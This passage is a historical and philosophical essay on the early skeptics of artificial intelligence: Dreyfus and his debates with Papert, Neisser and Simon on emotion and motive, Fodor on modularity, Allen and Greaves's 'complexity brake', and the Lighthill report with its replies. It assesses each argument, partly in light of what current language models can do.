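Cognitive simulation used programs as theories of how people think. Its main evidence was the match between programs and protocols, the transcripts of people thinking aloud, but Dreyfus thought the mismatches were more instructive. Newell and Simon reported that the General Problem Solver explained one subject's behavior with five exceptions. In one, the subject applied two forms of a logical rule together, while the program processed each separately. In another, he went back and corrected an earlier step, which the program had no equivalent for. Newell and Simon suggested that the subject might have handled the two forms one at a time without saying so, and that the program needed some hindsight about its own actions. Dreyfus compared them to the astronomers who kept adding epicycles to Ptolemy's system.

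Dreyfus also objected to the choice of tasks. Protocols came from logic and chess, where people can put some of their steps into words, not from recognizing patterns or understanding a language. The program that matched human behavior most closely was EPAM, Edward Feigenbaum's simulation of people memorizing nonsense syllables. Psychologists had invented that task to keep meaning out of the experiment, so he didn't think the program's success was evidence about understanding.

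Dreyfus's most serious charge was that Newell and Simon argued in a circle. They had postulated that thinking consists of elementary steps like a computer's, which allowed them to assume unconscious steps wherever a subject reported none. They later cited a "growing body of evidence" for the postulate, but that evidence consisted of the programs.

Dreyfus set the standard too high when he said a theory with five exceptions was like a law of falling bodies that failed for five objects. Few theories in psychology would meet it. But his charge of circularity is fair, because an investigator who may add unconscious steps at will can make almost any protocol agree with almost any program.

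Another argument for computer-like steps in the mind was that the brain is a physical object, a digital computer can in principle simulate any physical process, and so it can simulate thought. Dreyfus accepted the premises but answered with the example of charged particles in a solution, which settle into equilibrium. A computer can calculate the result step by step from equations, but the particles do not solve equations to settle. Likewise, a successful simulation of the brain's chemistry would not prove that people think by searching and sorting. Such a simulation was also not a practical route to AI, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would have taken prohibitively long.

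These arguments count only against human-like AI. Dreyfus recognized that researchers who wanted only to match human results could still hope to do so by other means, and that nobody could say in advance how far clever heuristics might go. To argue that this approach was limited too, he turned from how information is processed to the information a machine would have to process.

### Infinite facts, endless plans and circular context

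The relevance problem is the difficulty of picking out which of indefinitely many facts matter in a situation. Philosophers often discuss it under the name "frame problem." Dreyfus gave the example of a machine that bets on horse races. It might do better than an average handicapper by considering only each horse's age, jockey and past performance. But a horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or its jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. If the machine examines every fact that might matter, it will never finish, but if it excludes some in advance, it will sometimes miss one that an intelligent person would have taken into account. It can't sample the excluded facts at random either, because nobody can write a complete list of them to sample from.

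Papert called this the "superhuman human" fallacy. Any bettor will sometimes miss what another bettor notices, so a machine with the same failing may still be as intelligent as a person. This is a decisive reply to what Dreyfus had written. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the book he developed from the paper, Dreyfus restated the argument to avoid this objection. He granted that human handicappers are not omniscient, but said that they can recognize the relevance of an odd fact when they come across it. Papert had not explained how a machine would do that.

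Dreyfus argued that a second program written to decide which facts and operations are essential would need to make the same kind of distinction itself. That would take a third program, and so on without end unless a programmer stepped in. People avoid this regress because they often start with only a vague sense that something is wrong, and discover what they need by finding out what relieves that feeling.

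This argument proves less than it seems to, because people would be stuck in the same regress if they needed a rule for applying every rule. They are not stuck, so they must be able to respond to what matters without consulting a further rule. In his 1972 book, Dreyfus considered the possibility that the lowest-level rules apply automatically. He answered that skilled behavior might in that case just as well not depend on rules at any level. That is a good answer to someone who insists that people must be following rules, but it gives no reason why a machine could not have automatic responses too, whether built in or learned.

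The third argument was about context. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and their meanings depend on it in turn. Dreyfus reasoned that if a computer has to make every meaning definite, it must settle each word's meaning before it can settle any of the others.

Dreyfus found the same circle in chess. Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had remarked that a programmer would first have to specify what "danger" meant. Whether an attacked piece is in danger depends on whether a less valuable piece defends it, and whether capturing it would expose the attacker to a check or a forced mate. In an exchange, it also depends on who is ahead, who is on the offensive and what stage the game has reached. Dreyfus argued that the programmer would eventually have to define some of these conditions in terms of danger, so a complete definition would send the machine around in a loop. A cruder definition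 would make it play crudely. Human players make the idea only as precise as the current move requires.

Papert answered with two equations, *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99. Neither unknown can be found before the other, yet adding the equations gives 2*x* = 200, so *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. Programmers also routinely define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of *n* is *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1, so the calculation ends. Papert thought a programmer would naturally define danger this way. He accused Dreyfus of the "unthinkable fallacy," declaring a procedure impossible because one can't think how to carry it out.

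The equations resolve the circularity, but they don't help with the horse race, because they come with a complete list of unknowns and the bettor has no such list. The real programs Papert cites have the same limitation. Daniel Bobrow's program solved algebra problems stated in English by treating every story as a description of an algebraic relationship. Adolfo Guzman's program divided a line drawing into solid objects by combining many ambiguous clues, such as places where one edge runs into another to form a T. Both programs dealt with ambiguity, which Dreyfus had said computers could not do, but in both cases a person had already decided what kind of thing could be relevant.

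### Four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus used the human abilities to sort intelligent activity into four areas and to forecast what digital computers would achieve in each.

| Area | Examples | How people do it | Forecast in 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Memorizing nonsense syllables; translating word by word from a dictionary | By repetition, without regard to meaning or context | Programmable |
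| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe; checkers; proofs by a fixed procedure; reading a typed page | By explicit rules that do not depend on context | Programmable, with more progress to come |
| Complex formal | Chess; Go; proofs for which no fixed procedure exists | By an intuition of where to look, followed by calculation | Programmable only to a small extent; a person should guide the machine |
| Nonformal | Everyday language; riddles; open-ended problems; varied and distorted patterns | By a grasp of meaning and context that is never fully explicit | Not programmable on a digital computer |

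Dreyfus meant the table to explain why success in one area had not spread to others. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described the Logic Theorist as a way to learn how it is possible to prove theorems, play chess and understand English prose. Dreyfus objected that these tasks belong to different areas, so success at one gives no reason to expect success at another. He also pointed out that the logician Hao Wang had written a program that proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's test theorems in less than five minutes without any heuristics, so the Logic Theorist's methods were a handicap even for proving theorems.

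Papert disputed Dreyfus's distinction between checkers and chess. Dreyfus had written that in checkers one can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. Papert put the average number of legal moves in checkers at about seven, so looking that far ahead would mean examining 7<sup>20</sup> sequences, or about 80 quadrillion. At a million per second, this would take some 2,500 years. The two games therefore differ in degree, and nobody had shown where on the scale programs would have to stop. Dreyfus seems to have accepted this. In the 1972 version of the table, tic-tac-toe stays among the simple formal games, but he discusses Samuel's checkers program along with the complex ones. He also thanks Papert, among others, in the acknowledgments for help with the book.

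### The chess game of 1967

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play against a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. The program won easily. The newsletter *SIGART* printed the game, and its only comment was a phrase from the 1965 paper: "no chess program can play even amateur chess." Dreyfus replied indignantly that he had stated a fact about the programs of the time, not made a prediction.

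The text supports him, since the phrase comes from a survey of existing programs, and Dreyfus wrote elsewhere in the paper that he did not know how refined a program's definitions had to be for good or even mediocre chess. One win over a philosopher is also weak evidence of how far programs could go. But Dreyfus also predicted that heuristics would always discard some winning combinations, so there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. He also wrote that the boundary of what computers could do was near.

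Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program, which played creditable tournament chess, counted as a significant development. If it did, Dreyfus had misjudged where the boundary was, and his method of finding it was unreliable. If it did not, the boundary lay above most people's level of play, and researchers were not deluded to aim for ordinary human ability. Dreyfus never had a good answer to this. In *What Computers Can't Do* he cited Samuel's opinion that Greenblatt's program had stopped improving because its programmers had added too much special-purpose chess knowledge. Dreyfus was again drawing a conclusion from a few years of slow progress, and chess programs later beat the world's best players.

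### The body and background know-how

In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus described what programs lacked but not how people came to have it. Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he later argued that people have it both because they have bodies and because they live in a world that already matters to them.

Dreyfus held that the body supplies expectations that are partly vague and yet determine what the details mean. When someone reaches for a glass of water and gets milk by mistake, for example, the first sip tastes of neither until the drinker has the right expectation. The body also transfers these expectations from one sense or limb to another, so a person can recognize a rough surface with a hand, a foot or a glance. People learn bodily skills without doing geometry. Someone who touches an object while waving an arm at random needs only the instruction "Do that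 again" to touch it a second time.

This is persuasive as a description of people, but it does not show that a machine needs a body for every kind of understanding, or that a digital computer can't control a body. In an earlier article, Dreyfus had doubted that a computer could calculate an arm's movements fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert answered that this was a routine engineering question and that MIT's robot had already caught a ball.

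The other answer was background know-how. The philosopher Charles Taylor had extended the horse-racing example for Dreyfus. In Taylor's version, a jockey's mother died yesterday, and people often do less than their best after such a loss. A programmer can store that general fact, but nobody would think to label it "horse racing," because it bears on countless other situations. If the machine instead retrieves everything it knows about jockeys, men and horses, it will also retrieve facts about centaurs, and it must then test each fact for its effect on the race.

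A human handicapper does not work this way. He knows what it is like to try hard to win and how many things can spoil the effort, so he reads the obituary as bad news for his bet. Dreyfus and Taylor described this as a general capacity to act fittingly that nobody can fully spell out as facts or instructions. This is the best form of the relevance problem because it no longer depends on infinity or on superhuman bettors. Even a very fast index would not solve it, since the user must already know what to look up.

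The argument assumes that the machine stores separate facts and has to find the right one. A machine that learned from experience might respond to the obituary without looking anything up. Dreyfus considered whether computers could start out like children and learn to be intelligent. He suspected that learning would require the same human abilities, but said the question was beyond the psychology and computer techniques of the day.

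### Computers of an entirely different sort

In 1965, Dreyfus wrote that real progress in the two difficult areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort," and that the only existing prototype was the human brain. He expected these computers to be nondigital, and he quoted Shannon's hope for one that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities." His claim was therefore about method, and it left open the possibility that some machine would one day understand. It was still very broad, since it covered every practical program for a digital computer.

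Neural networks fit half of this description. They learn from examples without a programmer's rules, but engineers usually run them on digital computers. Dreyfus discussed them in a new introduction to the book, reissued as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He took them seriously as an alternative to symbolic AI, but now objected to how they generalize. A network has to treat new cases like the old ones they most resemble, but things can resemble each other in many ways. If all the apples in its training examples are red and all the pears green, it may take a green apple for a pear. Dreyfus thought a network would generalize as people do only if it shared much of their makeup, including their needs and their kind of body. He came to a similar conclusion in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007). He was hopeful about a theory of the brain as a constantly changing physical system, but held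 that a machine built on it would still need a model of a body like ours, with its desires, pleasures and pains, to find the same things significant that we do.

Large language models are the hardest test of Dreyfus's views so far, and their results count against him. A current model easily translates Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen. It runs on digital computers, although Dreyfus wrote "None" in his 1965 table for the kind of program that could handle natural language. It also has no body, although he wrote in 1972 that a machine able to use a natural language would, as far as anyone could tell, need one.

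The models' method looks much more like a vindication of Dreyfus. Nobody programmed them with the fact that toy boxes are bigger than fountain pens, or with a rule for when this matters. A typical model represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts the list based on the words before it, so "pen" gets different numbers after "toy box" than after "ink." The model learned to do this from examples. Dreyfus had said that people also learn to handle language from examples, and that they then use it without appeal to rules.

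The model's arithmetic could itself be called a set of rules, but these are not rules about pens and boxes, and Dreyfus's example of the charged particles already separates a process from the calculations that reproduce it. This defense seriously weakens his case against digital computers, however, because if one can do by arithmetic what nobody can write down as rules, then its being digital was never the obstacle. That leaves him with the narrower claim that people cannot produce general understanding by spelling out facts and rules for a machine.

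A language model may have borrowed its sense of what matters from the people whose text it learned from, who have bodies, place bets and lose their mothers. That would fit Dreyfus's account of where such know-how comes from. But he also saw no reason to suppose that a world organized around human bodies and needs "should be accessible by any other means." Training on people's writing about that world has turned out to be another means, at least for much of what they do with language.

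## The view that too little is known about the mind to build one soon

Dreyfus thought nobody could write human understanding down as rules. Someone who disagrees with him can still doubt that a thinking machine is close, because nobody yet knows how people think. Many who held this view had a favorable opinion of computers. Neisser had worked on a program that recognized patterns, the philosopher Jerry Fodor was a leading defender of the idea that thought is computation, and Paul Allen had co-founded Microsoft.

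### Neisser's three missing features

Neisser had studied with Gestalt psychologists, who held that people perceive wholes rather than collections of parts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering the Father of Cognitive Psychology*, he then worked with Selfridge on Pandemonium, a model of pattern recognition in which many small processes run at once. His 1967 textbook, *Cognitive Psychology*, gave the field its name.

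Four years before the textbook, Neisser published *The Imitation of Man by Machine* (1963) in *Science*. He argued that people who expected machines to think as humans do misunderstood human thought, and he named three features of it that no existing or contemplated program had.

One proposed difference between human thinking and computer programs was that human thinking takes place within a person's development and contributes to it. Working out a sum changes a child slightly, which affects how the child works out the next one. The Logic Theorist program kept the theorems it proved, but it used the same methods on the last theorem as on the first.

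Neisser also held that thinking begins in close association with feelings and never entirely loses the connection. A student working on a proof may be bored, or anxious about an exam, and either feeling can affect what he tries and when he gives up. Finally, Neisser held that almost everything people do serves several motives at once. The Logic Theorist's only goal was to find the proof, while the student may also want to pass the course, impress the teacher and get to lunch.

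A programmer who wanted to add feelings and motives would have found psychologists divided. Baars points out that between 1955 and 1965, experimental psychologists were turning toward mental processes while clinical psychology was moving away from them. Behaviorists were entering the clinic, and they regarded explanations based on wishes, fears and conflicts as unscientific.

### Simon's answer

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) accepted Neisser's description of existing programs. But he thought theorists could readily add emotion and multiple motives, and he explained how.

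Simon assumed that the brain does roughly one thing at a time. Such a system can still serve many motives by queuing its goals. To keep one goal from blocking the rest, it can stop working on that goal when it succeeds, when the result is good enough, when too much time has passed, or when it has tried every method it has. Simon called the last two impatience and discouragement. The system can also combine several motives in one test. For example, a gentleman's dinner has to satisfy his hunger, but he must also obtain the roast beef legally, have it cooked, and eat it with a knife and fork in suitable clothes. Simon saw no need to single out one of these conditions as the goal.

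A queue is dangerous when something urgent happens, so Simon added an interruption mechanism. While the main task continues, another process monitors for loud noises, bodily needs and alarming memories, and can interrupt the task. Simon identified much of emotion with these interruptions. His theory explains why people become calmer with practice. A beginning cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but learns with experience to do both. EPAM, the program that memorized nonsense syllables, already had a simple mechanism of this kind, which let it stop studying one syllable when the next appeared.

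This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a program must be single-minded, but it only partly meets Neisser's objections. Simon treated emotion as something that interrupts thinking, whereas Neisser had said that thinking starts from emotion. Simon also largely ignored the feelings themselves. His example of a program with several goals was a chess program that evaluated both the safety of its pieces and control of the center. Both goals serve winning, so a programmer can decide how to weight them by testing which weights win more games. A speaker who wants both to inform an audience and to be loved by it has no such common measure for the two goals. Simon left the subject of growth to another paper.

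Growth is also the only item on Neisser's list that clearly matters for human-level AI. A machine might do a lawyer's work without feeling anxious, but it could hardly do it without building on what it had learned.

### Fodor on perception and general reasoning

By the 1980s psychologists had learned a great deal about vision and language, but much less about how people decide what to believe. Fodor offered an explanation in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He held that perception and the recognition of speech depend on modules, systems that each do one job quickly and automatically, without access to most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because the fins at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the visual system evidently does not use that knowledge.

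This makes a module relatively easy to study. It draws on a limited stock of information, so a researcher can hope to identify that information and write a program that uses it. Fodor thought general reasoning, which he assigned to "central systems," has no such limit.

Suppose a woman comes home and finds a puddle on the kitchen floor. She suspects the dishwasher. Then she sees the oven clock flashing, concludes that the power went out, and looks in the freezer, where the ice has melted.

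Fodor would have called this reasoning *isotropic*, meaning that any belief can turn out to be relevant to any other, as the oven clock is to the puddle. He would also have called it *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that the support for a conclusion depends on the person's beliefs as a whole. The power failure is the better explanation when the clock and the puddle are considered together, because it accounts for both, while a leaking dishwasher accounts only for the puddle.

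In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor used these properties to argue against the standard computational theory of mind, which he had done much to establish. In that theory, a mental process responds to the form of a symbolic expression, and the form stays the same wherever the expression occurs. But the importance of a belief depends on what else the person believes. If nobody in the house has ever set the oven clock, it always flashes, and the woman can conclude nothing from the flashing. A program therefore can't determine from the form of the sentence "the clock is flashing" whether the flashing matters.

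Fodor considered two solutions. The program might treat everything the woman believes as one enormous expression, which he thought hopeless in practice. Or it might use a heuristic to select a few beliefs, but the choice of heuristic could depend on anything she knows. This is the relevance problem again, although Fodor, unlike Dreyfus, thought much of the mind works by computation.

Fodor's book was largely a reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose *How the Mind Works* (1997) described the mind as a collection of many specialized modules. Fodor objected that something has to decide which module gets which problem. If one module deals with plumbing and another with electricity, someone who finds a puddle must decide which kind of problem it is before either module can start, and that takes the general reasoning the modules were supposed to replace.

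Pinker answered in 2005 that Fodor had taken his standard for human reasoning from science, in which whole communities test a theory against everything they know, sometimes for centuries. Individuals, Pinker argued, do much worse.

Pinker is right about the standard, and Papert had made a similar complaint about Dreyfus's bettor. Still, people notice things like the clock often enough to need an explanation, and in 2000 nobody had a program that could do so across everyday life. Fodor argued less convincingly when he inferred a limit on classical computation from the failure of known methods. An expression may keep its form while a program's response to it depends on everything else in the program's memory. Making that response sensible in a reasonable time is difficult, but Fodor did not prove that it is impossible.

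Fodor did not expect neural networks to help either, partly for reasons he and Zenon Pylyshyn had published in 1988. But a current language model readily suggests the freezer when told about the puddle and the clock.

### The complexity brake

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a "singularity" around 2045, when machines would surpass all human capabilities. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves replied that faster computers would not be enough. Someone would also have to write the software, which they thought would require "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition."

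AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument down into three possible sources for the software, none of which Allen and Greaves expected to succeed by 2045:

- **Understanding the brain.** Researchers had barely begun to do this, and discoveries in the field come irregularly.
- **Duplicating a brain.** Even with a good scan, researchers would need to know how the parts behave.
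- **Building an equivalent from scratch.** AI research seemed far from this and was not visibly speeding up.

Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with a bird: nobody could simulate its flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone. On the third route, they pointed out that existing programs were brittle. The best medical diagnosis programs contained detailed knowledge of the human body but could not infer that a tightrope walker must have an excellent sense of balance.

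Allen and Greaves's most original point was the "complexity brake," the idea that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. The brain is an extreme case. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes a passage in which they contrast a computer's billions of identical transistors with a brain in which evolution has shaped every structure "to do a particular thing." Neuroscientists had found, for example, that connections between neurons can grow stronger with use and that the brain can reorganize itself, and each discovery gave them more to explain even as it explained something.

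Such a brake could hold progress to a steady rate even if research resources grew exponentially. For example, if each discovery requires twice the resources of the one before, and the available resources double every two years, scientists will make about one discovery every two years indefinitely.

Whether steady progress will be enough by 2045 depends on how many discoveries are needed, and Allen and Greaves did not estimate that number. AI Impacts makes a similar criticism, that slow progress and a long way to go don't determine whether researchers will get there by a particular date. The complexity brake is a plausible reason to distrust Kurzweil's schedule, but it isn't a basis for an alternative schedule.

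### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had borrowed the title of his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, apparently without reading it. He also denied that software was not improving, citing a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, some 43 million times faster. Better hardware made it about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms about 43,000 times.

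Kurzweil rejected the complexity brake, arguing that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the genome is too small to hold a complicated one. He estimated that the genome contains about 50 million bytes of information once repetition is removed, and that about half of this concerns the brain. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, so 25 million bytes cannot specify each one separately. The genome must instead describe patterns that the growing brain repeats many times, with learning adding the detail.

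This refutes the idea that evolution designed every circuit individually, but it doesn't show that the brain is easy to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet people have studied the game for more than two thousand years and still have more to learn about it. The planning example has a similar weakness. The researchers knew exactly what counted as a solution and needed only a faster way to find one, whereas Allen and Greaves were describing a problem that nobody could state so precisely.

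Kurzweil agreed that studying the brain was a good way to get the software, but he thought researchers would learn and copy its principles sooner than the skeptics expected. The science writer Matt Ridley reports that Kurzweil argued again in his next book, *How to Create a Mind*, that fully understanding and simulating the brain was closer than most people thought. Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot, had founded a company in 2005 to pursue human-level AI through neuroscience. The computer scientist Peter Kassan replied that the idea was not new and that the goal was still far off. In these exchanges both sides looked to the brain for the design, and they disagreed mainly about how long it would take to work it out.

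### Does understanding have to come first?

The skeptics all assumed that people can't build a mind until they understand one, though some relied on this assumption more than others. None of them claimed that a thinking machine was impossible.

Neisser made a claim about the methods of existing and contemplated programs, and his target was human-like AI. Fodor also made a claim about method, in his case classical computation. He was unusually pessimistic because he had no better method to suggest, but he never doubted that the brain is a physical thing that somehow does this kind of reasoning. Allen and Greaves made a claim about timing, writing that a singularity "might one day occur" but would be "a very long time coming." Their date depends much more directly than Neisser's or Fodor's argument on the premise that engineers need a science of cognition, because if they can do without one,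 its slow progress no longer matters.

The premise that building a mind requires understanding it is close to true for human-like AI. Somebody might by luck build a machine that thinks as people do, but nobody could confirm that it does without knowing how people think.

A machine with the full range of human abilities would refute the premise that people must understand the mind to build one, if its builders could not explain how those abilities work. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) suggests one possible route, arguing that scanning allows people to simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves fairly answered that a simulation needs rules for how its parts behave. But knowing how a neuron behaves is much less than knowing how a person reasons, so their answer doesn't show that a simulation needs a full science of cognition.

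Engineers might also get the same results by different means. In the 2011 forum discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one commenter objected that Allen was too concerned with replicating human intelligence. The commenter also suspected that a program that could make the inference about the tightrope walker would not be far from "Strong AI," a common name for human-level AI. Language models now make that inference easily.

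Learning poses the most serious challenge to the premise. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, although it took a very long time. Samuel's checkers program improved by playing against itself until it could beat him, so he did not need to know how to play as well as it did. But he had to choose which features of the board it would consider, and the rules of the game determined who had won. A more general learner would need a measure of success for many kinds of task and a way to find useful features for itself. Its builders would have to understand the training procedure, but not necessarily the abilities it produces. Large language models have made considerable progress this way.

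Allen and Greaves thought that the complexity brake would also slow attempts to build intelligence from scratch. That is plausible if people have to design each part and make it work with all the others, but much less so if more data and computation can improve the whole system without anyone first working out what each part should do.

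## Lighthill's view that general methods fail as problems grow

Allen and Greaves were concerned with how much people would have to learn before they could build a mind. Nearly forty years earlier, the British mathematician James Lighthill had focused more on the computation a machine would need. He argued that a method can work on a small problem and be useless on a large one, because the number of possibilities grows much faster than the problem does. Dreyfus had also mentioned exponential growth, but Lighthill made it his main general explanation for AI's disappointments, and he was advising the funders of AI research in Britain.

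### An outsider's two months

The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The Edinburgh group also wanted a PDP-10, an expensive American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. The council's head, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for an independent opinion. Lighthill, a Cambridge professor of applied mathematics known for his work in fluid dynamics, had never worked on AI. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers, finished his report in July 1972, and warned that it was a "highly personal view." The council published it in 1973 with four replies, and Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the whole volume.

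Historians have questioned Lighthill's independence. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the SRC gave him a preliminary steer, and argues that he believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, which would have inclined him against much of AI from the start. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill had not asked leading Americans such as Minsky and McCarthy for their opinions and had listed them only because he had read their papers. These are good reasons not to treat the report as a fair survey of expert opinion, but they do not affect his argument about search, which anyone can check.

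### Two kinds of research he liked and one he did not

Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

- **Advanced automation (A)** aims to replace people in particular jobs, such as reading print, assembling products or working out the structure of a molecule.
- **Computer-based research on the central nervous system (C)** aims to explain how brains and minds work. It includes models of memory, vision and language.
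- **Bridge work (B)**, which he also called "building robots," imitates human abilities without doing a useful job. Its programs played chess, solved puzzles and stacked blocks, and its supporters hoped to contribute to both automation and psychology.

Michie had drawn a very similar map for the SRC in 1965, with a question mark on the bridge. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his own map from it, directly or indirectly.

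Lighthill approved of psychological modeling because experiments could test it. A psychologist who models memory can compare the program's mistakes with people's, and the model is useful even if it explains nothing except memory. Lighthill found general agreement that such programs had helped psychologists separate theories that might be true from those that could not be made to work. He thought some of the best models came from experimental psychologists who knew the data thoroughly and had learned to program.

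The practical test of automation was whether it did a job better than ordinary engineering, which was hard to beat. A British company had used conventional methods to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and had satisfied the regulator that its failure rate was below one in ten million.

A general problem solver passed neither test, since nobody needed its solutions and it did not have to reach them as people do. Its main attraction was its generality, but Lighthill thought the evidence was against that. General problem-solving programs had always performed disappointingly on actual problems, and he found that programs worked only when their programmers had put in a great deal of knowledge about one subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemicals from mass spectrometer readings and owed its success to a very careful study of such readings.

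Lighthill also thought that intellect was only a small part of what makes people effective. He wrote that without feelings and relationships, nobody can tell which problems are worth solving. This is close to Neisser's view, but Lighthill did not rely on this argument, because he thought general AI had failed even by its own standards.

### The combinatorial explosion

Suppose a program has to find the right sequence of twenty steps, with ten choices at each step. There are 100 sequences of two steps, 1,000 of three, and 10<sup>20</sup> of twenty. A computer that checks a million sequences per second would need 10<sup>14</sup> seconds, or about three million years, to try them all. In general, *n* choices at each of *r* steps give *n*<sup>*r*</sup> sequences. This exponential growth is called the combinatorial explosion.

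A faster computer helps little. One that is a thousand times faster still needs about 3,000 years for the twenty steps. In any given time, it can solve problems only three steps longer than the old computer could.

Lighthill was particularly worried that general methods would fail as a machine was given more knowledge. A program that has 100 facts and tries them in groups of five has about 75 million groups to consider. With 1,000 facts, it has about 8 trillion, or roughly 110,000 times as many. A program that combines facts blindly therefore soon becomes unusable as more facts are added.

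Lighthill made the same objection to the most impressive program of the time, written by Terry Winograd at MIT. It could discuss a table-top world of colored blocks in English, carry out commands and ask about ambiguous ones. Lighthill called it a triumph of human intelligence, but he pointed out that it took a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the same methods to a much wider range of subjects. He was right about those methods, and the computers that eventually held everyday conversations used very different ones.

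### Why heuristics were not enough

AI researchers used heuristics because they knew that they could not search everything. Suppose a good rule of thumb cuts the ten choices at each step to three. The number of twenty-step sequences falls to 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, and the computer finishes in an hour. But the number still grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the problem has forty steps, the same heuristic leaves 3<sup>40</sup> sequences, and the computer needs about 385,000 years.

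Lighthill's own objection was that the heuristics came from people. A chess program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a formula its programmers had built from their knowledge of chess. Lighthill concluded that the programmers had supplied the intelligence and the computer the speed. Even so, the best programs played only as well as good English club players. A programmer who wanted the machine to do something else had to start again with new heuristics, so the approach was a way to make many specialized programs rather than one general one.

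Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who mostly agreed with Lighthill, mentioned an exception. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael had proved that a search guided by an estimate of the remaining distance will find the shortest path if the estimate is never too high. On a road map, for example, the straight-line distance is never too high. The theorem applies to every problem of this form, but somebody still has to find a good estimate, and few problems have one as convenient as straight-line distance.

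The combinatorial explosion rules out exhaustive search, and in 1972 nobody had a general way to avoid it. But people face the same enormous numbers of possibilities and manage anyway, so the explosion does not show that general intelligence is impossible. Lighthill suspected, though he offered little evidence, that people manage because evolution has given the brain specialized hardware, and that clever software might never reproduce the brain's ability to organize itself.

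### The forecast

Lighthill predicted that AI would split into separate fields over the next twenty-five years. Automation would become more specialized and merge with engineering, while the computer models would merge with psychology and neurobiology. Work meant to bridge the two would keep failing, lose prestige and eventually its funding.

Lighthill refused to look past the end of the century because he thought such speculation too uncertain to influence any decision about research. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale store of knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. But he reported that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect even a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before 2001. His claims were about the methods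 of the day and what to expect by 2001, and he never said that human-level AI was impossible.

No such general system appeared by 2000. The prediction of a split was partly right too. *The Early Days of the AISB* (Alonso, 2024), a short history of the British AI society, describes how its members began to split into separate groups. A British Robot Association appeared in 1977, Michie started a group for expert systems, and psychologists who felt alienated joined the new Cognitive Science Society in 1979. In a 1986 interview, Lighthill said that AI had developed very much as he forecast. But researchers never stopped looking for general methods, and since the 2010s the split has partly reversed, because similar neural networks now handle vision, speech and language.

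### Sutherland's defense of basic research

Stuart Sutherland, a professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, wrote the longest reply. He proposed that B should stand for "basic" research, aimed at finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behavior, whether or not they are useful or found in any animal. Lighthill had given no reason why this was not a worthwhile science.

Sutherland thought that psychology could not take over this work, because psychologists have to reproduce human limitations. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, so a model of human memory must have the same limit, but someone studying intelligence in general can ignore it. He thought automation could not take over either, because an engineer should choose the cheapest solution, even if it is dull. For example, an aircraft can land by following a radio beam, but this reveals nothing about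 intelligence.

He also defended robots. When a person describes a scene to a computer, the person has already done much of the work of seeing. Researchers only discovered how messy real images are when they connected cameras to their programs. An image can lack visible lines for some edges and contain other lines that are not edges. The program has to use knowledge about solid objects and lighting at every stage to work out what is there.

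Sutherland replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that learning how to write and combine heuristics was a large part of their science. He called Lighthill's doubt about large stores of knowledge "almost an act of faith," since nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go. This is fair, but he conceded the most important point, which is that a general machine would have to develop its own heuristics for each new subject and no solution to that problem was in sight.

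### Longuet-Higgins and cognitive science

Christopher Longuet-Higgins had been a professor of theoretical chemistry before he moved to Edinburgh to study the mind with computers. He agreed with Lighthill that the main justification for AI was what it could reveal about human thought, but he thought Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware. Nobody can understand a computer from its circuits without knowing about its programs, and he thought the same was true of people.

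Longuet-Higgins wanted researchers to write their theories of language, vision and reasoning as programs, because the defects of such a theory show up as soon as the program runs. He grouped the relevant sciences as mathematical, linguistic, psychological and physiological, and suggested calling them all "cognitive science," a name that lasted. His case for using computers to understand human thinking did not depend on anyone building a machine with the full range of human abilities.

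Longuet-Higgins's reply was mixed, although Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, puts him "firmly on Lighthill's side." He sympathized with Sutherland's defense of basic AI because he thought that some problems recur across all of cognitive science, which would give a general theory something to explain. Proving a theorem, following a conversation at a noisy party and reading an aunt's handwriting all seemed to him to require bringing together a wide range of knowledge very quickly.

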